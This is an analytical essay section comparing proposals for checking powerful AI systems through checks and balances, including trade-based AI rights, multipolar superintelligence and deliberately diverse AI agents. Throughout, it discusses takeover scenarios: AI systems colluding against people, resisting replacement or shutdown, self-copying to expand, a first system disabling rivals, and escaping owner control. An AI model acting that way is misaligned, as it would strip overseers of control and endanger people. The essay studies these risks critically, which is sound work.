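*Gaming the Future*, a book published by the non-profit Foresight Institute, takes the American constitution as a model and predicts that a variety of AI systems will reproduce its checks and balances. The systems would deal with people and each other through voluntary exchange, under property rights and contracts that software helps to enforce. The aim is to make these institutions attractive enough that powerful newcomers would rather join them than replace them. The book treats a takeover by any single power, even a well-meaning one, as the worst case, because sole control attracts those who want power.

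This plan supplies Madison's variety of interests and is meant to keep any one of them from dominating. It assumes that the AI systems will have trouble combining, and a critic of the book objected to this assumption. The critic argued that the American constitution works partly because politicians have a limited ability to collude, whereas AI systems may be able to exchange ideas in a richer form than words and agree on a contract within seconds. They might then cooperate much more closely with each other than with people. People could end up in the position of cats, which get people to feed them, house them and pay for their medical care but have no say when people cooperate to have them spayed.

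The analogy is imperfect because cats didn't build people and can't switch them off. But it shows that members of a stronger group can cooperate voluntarily with each other and still impose their decisions on a weaker group.

The critic also doubted that anyone could define a voluntary interaction well enough. Computers give off heat, for example, and a very large population of AI systems might warm the Earth enough to harm living things. Someone would have to decide whether that heat counted as something the systems were doing to people without their consent. Property rights can't settle this by themselves, because the question is what those rights include, and the most powerful party may end up answering it. The critic expected an outcome somewhere between AI systems forming a single bloc and the book's optimistic view, but could not tell which it would be closer to.

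### Trade in place of votes

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose restraining AI systems through commerce. The law treats AI systems as their makers' property. A company has good reason to replace a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40% if it can have one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the system has an equally good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side tries to disable the other although both would be better off at peace.

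They reject two obvious remedies. Threatening AI systems with punishment would hardly deter them, because a system that already expects people to shut it down has little more to lose. Giving systems a right not to be shut down would also fail in many cases, because people couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting that right as the systems became more capable, and the right would take from people whatever it gave the systems.

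Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies can. Courts could not enforce a promise between people and AI systems not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. But they could enforce small exchanges, such as computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each exchange would leave both sides better off, and the prospect of many more would give both a reason to keep the peace. Owning property would also give AI systems something to lose, so fines and other penalties could begin to deter them.

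The argument depends on how long trade is likely to last. Suppose one side could gain 40 units by destroying the other now, while peaceful trade brings it 3 units a year. If there is a 95% chance each year that trade will continue into the next, the expected value of trade is 60 units (3 ÷ 0.05), and peace is the better choice. If the chance is 90%, the expected value is only 30 units, and that side would gain more by attacking.

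Salib and Goldstein think trade between people and AI systems could stay worthwhile for much longer than many people expect. Even if AI systems were better than people at every task, their time might be so valuable that they would pay people to do the less valuable work. Economists call this comparative advantage. Copying could weaken it, though. Suppose a system's research is worth $1,000 an hour, and inspecting a building would take it an hour. The system would do better to pay a person $50 for the inspection than to stop its research. But if it could run another copy for $5 worth of chips and electricity, it would use the copy. People would keep the job only while chips were so scarce that running the copy meant giving up more valuable work.

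This proposal substitutes trade for the republican principle, so an aggressor loses its trading partners instead of a vote. Salib and Goldstein think political rights for AI systems are probably unnecessary. Their basic argument doesn't require a variety of AI systems, since the incentive to trade would exist even with one. But they must assume that no system could soon do without people, and that courts could enforce a judgment against a system that refused to pay.

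In an online debate about such rights, one objector challenged Madison's premises, arguing that a Madisonian system works for people because each person can do only so much alone. Anyone who wants much power has to recruit others, which gives the rest time to notice and unite. By contrast, the objector said, an AI system could copy itself, share memories among the copies and operate any number of robots. The others would have to detect every attempt to expand, even underground or elsewhere in the solar system.

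A defender of rights replied that copies have drawbacks for the original system. They need hosting, compete with it for customers, and may turn against it as their experiences diverge. A system that joined others in destroying humanity would also be left with partners that had just shown how ruthless they were, and with nobody to build and repair its servers.

This is a good account of why such a plan would be foolish today. Most of these reasons would no longer hold once robots could maintain data centres, and a system whose only goal is an outcome in the world may be indifferent to which copy achieves it. The objection seems more serious than the worry about collusion, because a system that can become powerful by copying itself does not need allies with different goals.

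### Are several powers safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare a future with one superintelligent system to a future with many. They suppose that each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning its values match humanity's. A single dominant system would then give people a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would be aligned. People could also join coalitions, as small states do in international politics, so they might keep some influence even if most systems were misaligned.

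The comparison depends on the systems being independent. If fifty systems each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that none is aligned is only about 0.5%. But if a shared training method makes them all aligned or all misaligned, the chance that none is aligned is 90%, the same as for a single system.

If only a tenth of the systems were aligned, they would also lose every vote against the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument therefore depends on the republican principle being false, because the aligned minority has to be able to protect people by bargaining, blocking or fighting. A minority with these powers might be enough. But a misaligned minority might then be able to harm people even where most systems were aligned, so the argument is most attractive to someone who expects alignment usually to fail.

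Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that if several powerful AI systems fought long wars, people could die as bystanders even if many of the systems were on their side. Madison had noticed the same danger for the smaller cities of ancient Greece. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still tentatively prefer having several powerful systems, but accept that frequent conflict could reverse that judgement.

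It is also unclear whether several powers would coexist for long. In one model, the first system to become capable tries to disable its rivals before they can defend themselves. It succeeds if *A* < *L* + *D*, where *A* is the time it needs to prepare an attack, *L* is how far the second system lags behind it, and *D* is the time the second system needs to prepare a defence. If the lag is 15 days, a defence takes 3 days and an attack takes 30, the second system is ready on day 18 and both survive. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, the first system wins on day 6, long before its rival can defend itself.

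There is a provisional case that both defence and the lag will take longer than attack, and either would be enough for a single winner. Part of the evidence is research on cybersecurity, where attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides invest little, though heavier investment may favour defenders. Madison could take the variety of American interests for granted because no state was likely to eliminate the other twelve. People who want many AI powers to check each other would first have to keep the earliest one from getting too far ahead.

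### Deliberately different AI systems

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) recommends making AI systems differ on purpose, which it calls "agentic neurodivergence". Developers would give AI agents different objectives and ways of reasoning. One might try to produce the best overall outcome, while another followed strict rules. The idea is that if one system began to behave harmfully, others could counterbalance it, according to *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) from King's College London, where some of the researchers work.

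The paper starts with a proof that no general procedure can guarantee control over sufficiently powerful AI systems. The proof uses the undecidability of the halting problem, which Alan Turing established in 1936 by showing that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. The researchers infer from their result that misalignment is inevitable and that people should make use of it.

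That inference goes too far. No method can determine for every program whether it will stop, but engineers can prove that some programs will, and they might likewise build particular AI systems whose behaviour they can check. If the result rules out guarantees about one powerful system, it also rules out a guarantee that the proposed remedy, a collection of such systems, will stay in balance.

The researchers held debates on ten ethical topics, including euthanasia, free speech and the exploitation of the Earth. They held one set with commercial models, such as ChatGPT and Grok, and another with openly available ones. A human expert tried to provoke the commercial models into extreme positions. Among the open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama had instructions to do the provoking. A debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row, and the researchers analysed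 1,029 comments in all.

The researchers grouped the comments by meaning. At their most varied, the open models' comments formed more than 12 clusters, compared with a peak of five for the commercial models in the team's longer preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025). The open models also changed their opinions often, mostly under the influence of the two provocateurs, while the commercial models seldom did. The researchers conclude that the open models formed the more resilient ecosystem.

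The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The open models faced two AI provocateurs, while the commercial models faced one human, which probably explains some of the difference, according to the preprint. The number of clusters measures how varied the models' writing was, which may have little to do with how they would act. The debates did not measure resilience, which would mean that the varied group did less harm or recovered from it better. Some open models, including Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the provocateurs, so the susceptibility to influence that might let a good system correct a bad one also let bad arguments spread.

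According to King's College London, the researchers answer that the commercial models' rigidity would make them harder to correct if they had already gone wrong. That is plausible, but the provocateurs were arguing for extreme positions, so resisting them was mostly a good sign. A better test would start with a group that had settled on a harmful position and see whether a well-behaved newcomer could shift it.

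The preprint also contains the group's closest equivalent to Madison's arithmetic. It argues that if the agents have unrelated objectives, the chance that all of them adopt harmful behaviour at the same time falls exponentially as their number grows. This is correct if the agents are independent. If each has a 10% chance of behaving harmfully, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. But this is reassuring only if harm requires every agent to take part. If three are enough to cause harm, adding agents increases the risk unless the others can stop them.

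Madison's first premise is that interests differ, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues meet it by having developers create the differences. They assume that the well-behaved systems will be strong enough to restrain the others and willing to do so. Madison might have objected to creating differences deliberately, since he mocked the idea of creating new parties to check the old ones.

### AI as a fourth power

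Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues balance AI against people, governments and companies instead of balancing AI systems against each other. They treat AI as a fourth "societal actor" because others already have to adapt to its decisions, but they don't claim that it is conscious or a legal person. They ask how each of the four can check the others. People can refuse to use AI systems, governments can ban them or require an off-switch, and companies control their training data and can limit their capabilities.

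The proposed "Madisonian architecture" divides checks on AI between local and central institutions. Communities could veto the use of an AI system in their area, and the system's authority to make decisions would lapse unless renewed. Public, private and open-source developers would compete. At the centre, independent bodies could demand evidence from those who run AI systems, and the law would bar AI from some decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. Governments would also own some AI infrastructure, so that they and the public wouldn't depend entirely on companies.

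Although the paper cites *Federalist 10*, its plan is closer to the separation of powers in *Federalist 51*. It doesn't require AI systems to disagree. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues leave open whether different kinds of AI system will come to use power in similar ways, and most of their checks would be just as useful if they did. That is an advantage over the other proposals, given the evidence that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

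The plan would mainly give people an organised way to resist together, through local vetoes and oversight bodies, much as Madison expected the state governments to do. It assumes that votes and laws still decide what happens, because a veto protects a town only if the AI system, or the company running it, obeys. The plan covers only liberal democracies with market economies, where that assumption mostly holds today. It would hold less well for a system that had escaped its owner's control.

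The three human powers may also be less independent of AI than the plan needs. A regulator that uses one company's model to audit another's could inherit the same blind spots, and a government that runs its tax offices and defences on AI systems can't easily threaten to switch them off. The main worry in the paper is "governance theater", in which committees multiply while decisions stall. The plan calls for small, powerful central bodies and local ones that act "at the speed of code". People can't deliberate at that speed, so the local bodies would probably have to rely on AI systems as well.
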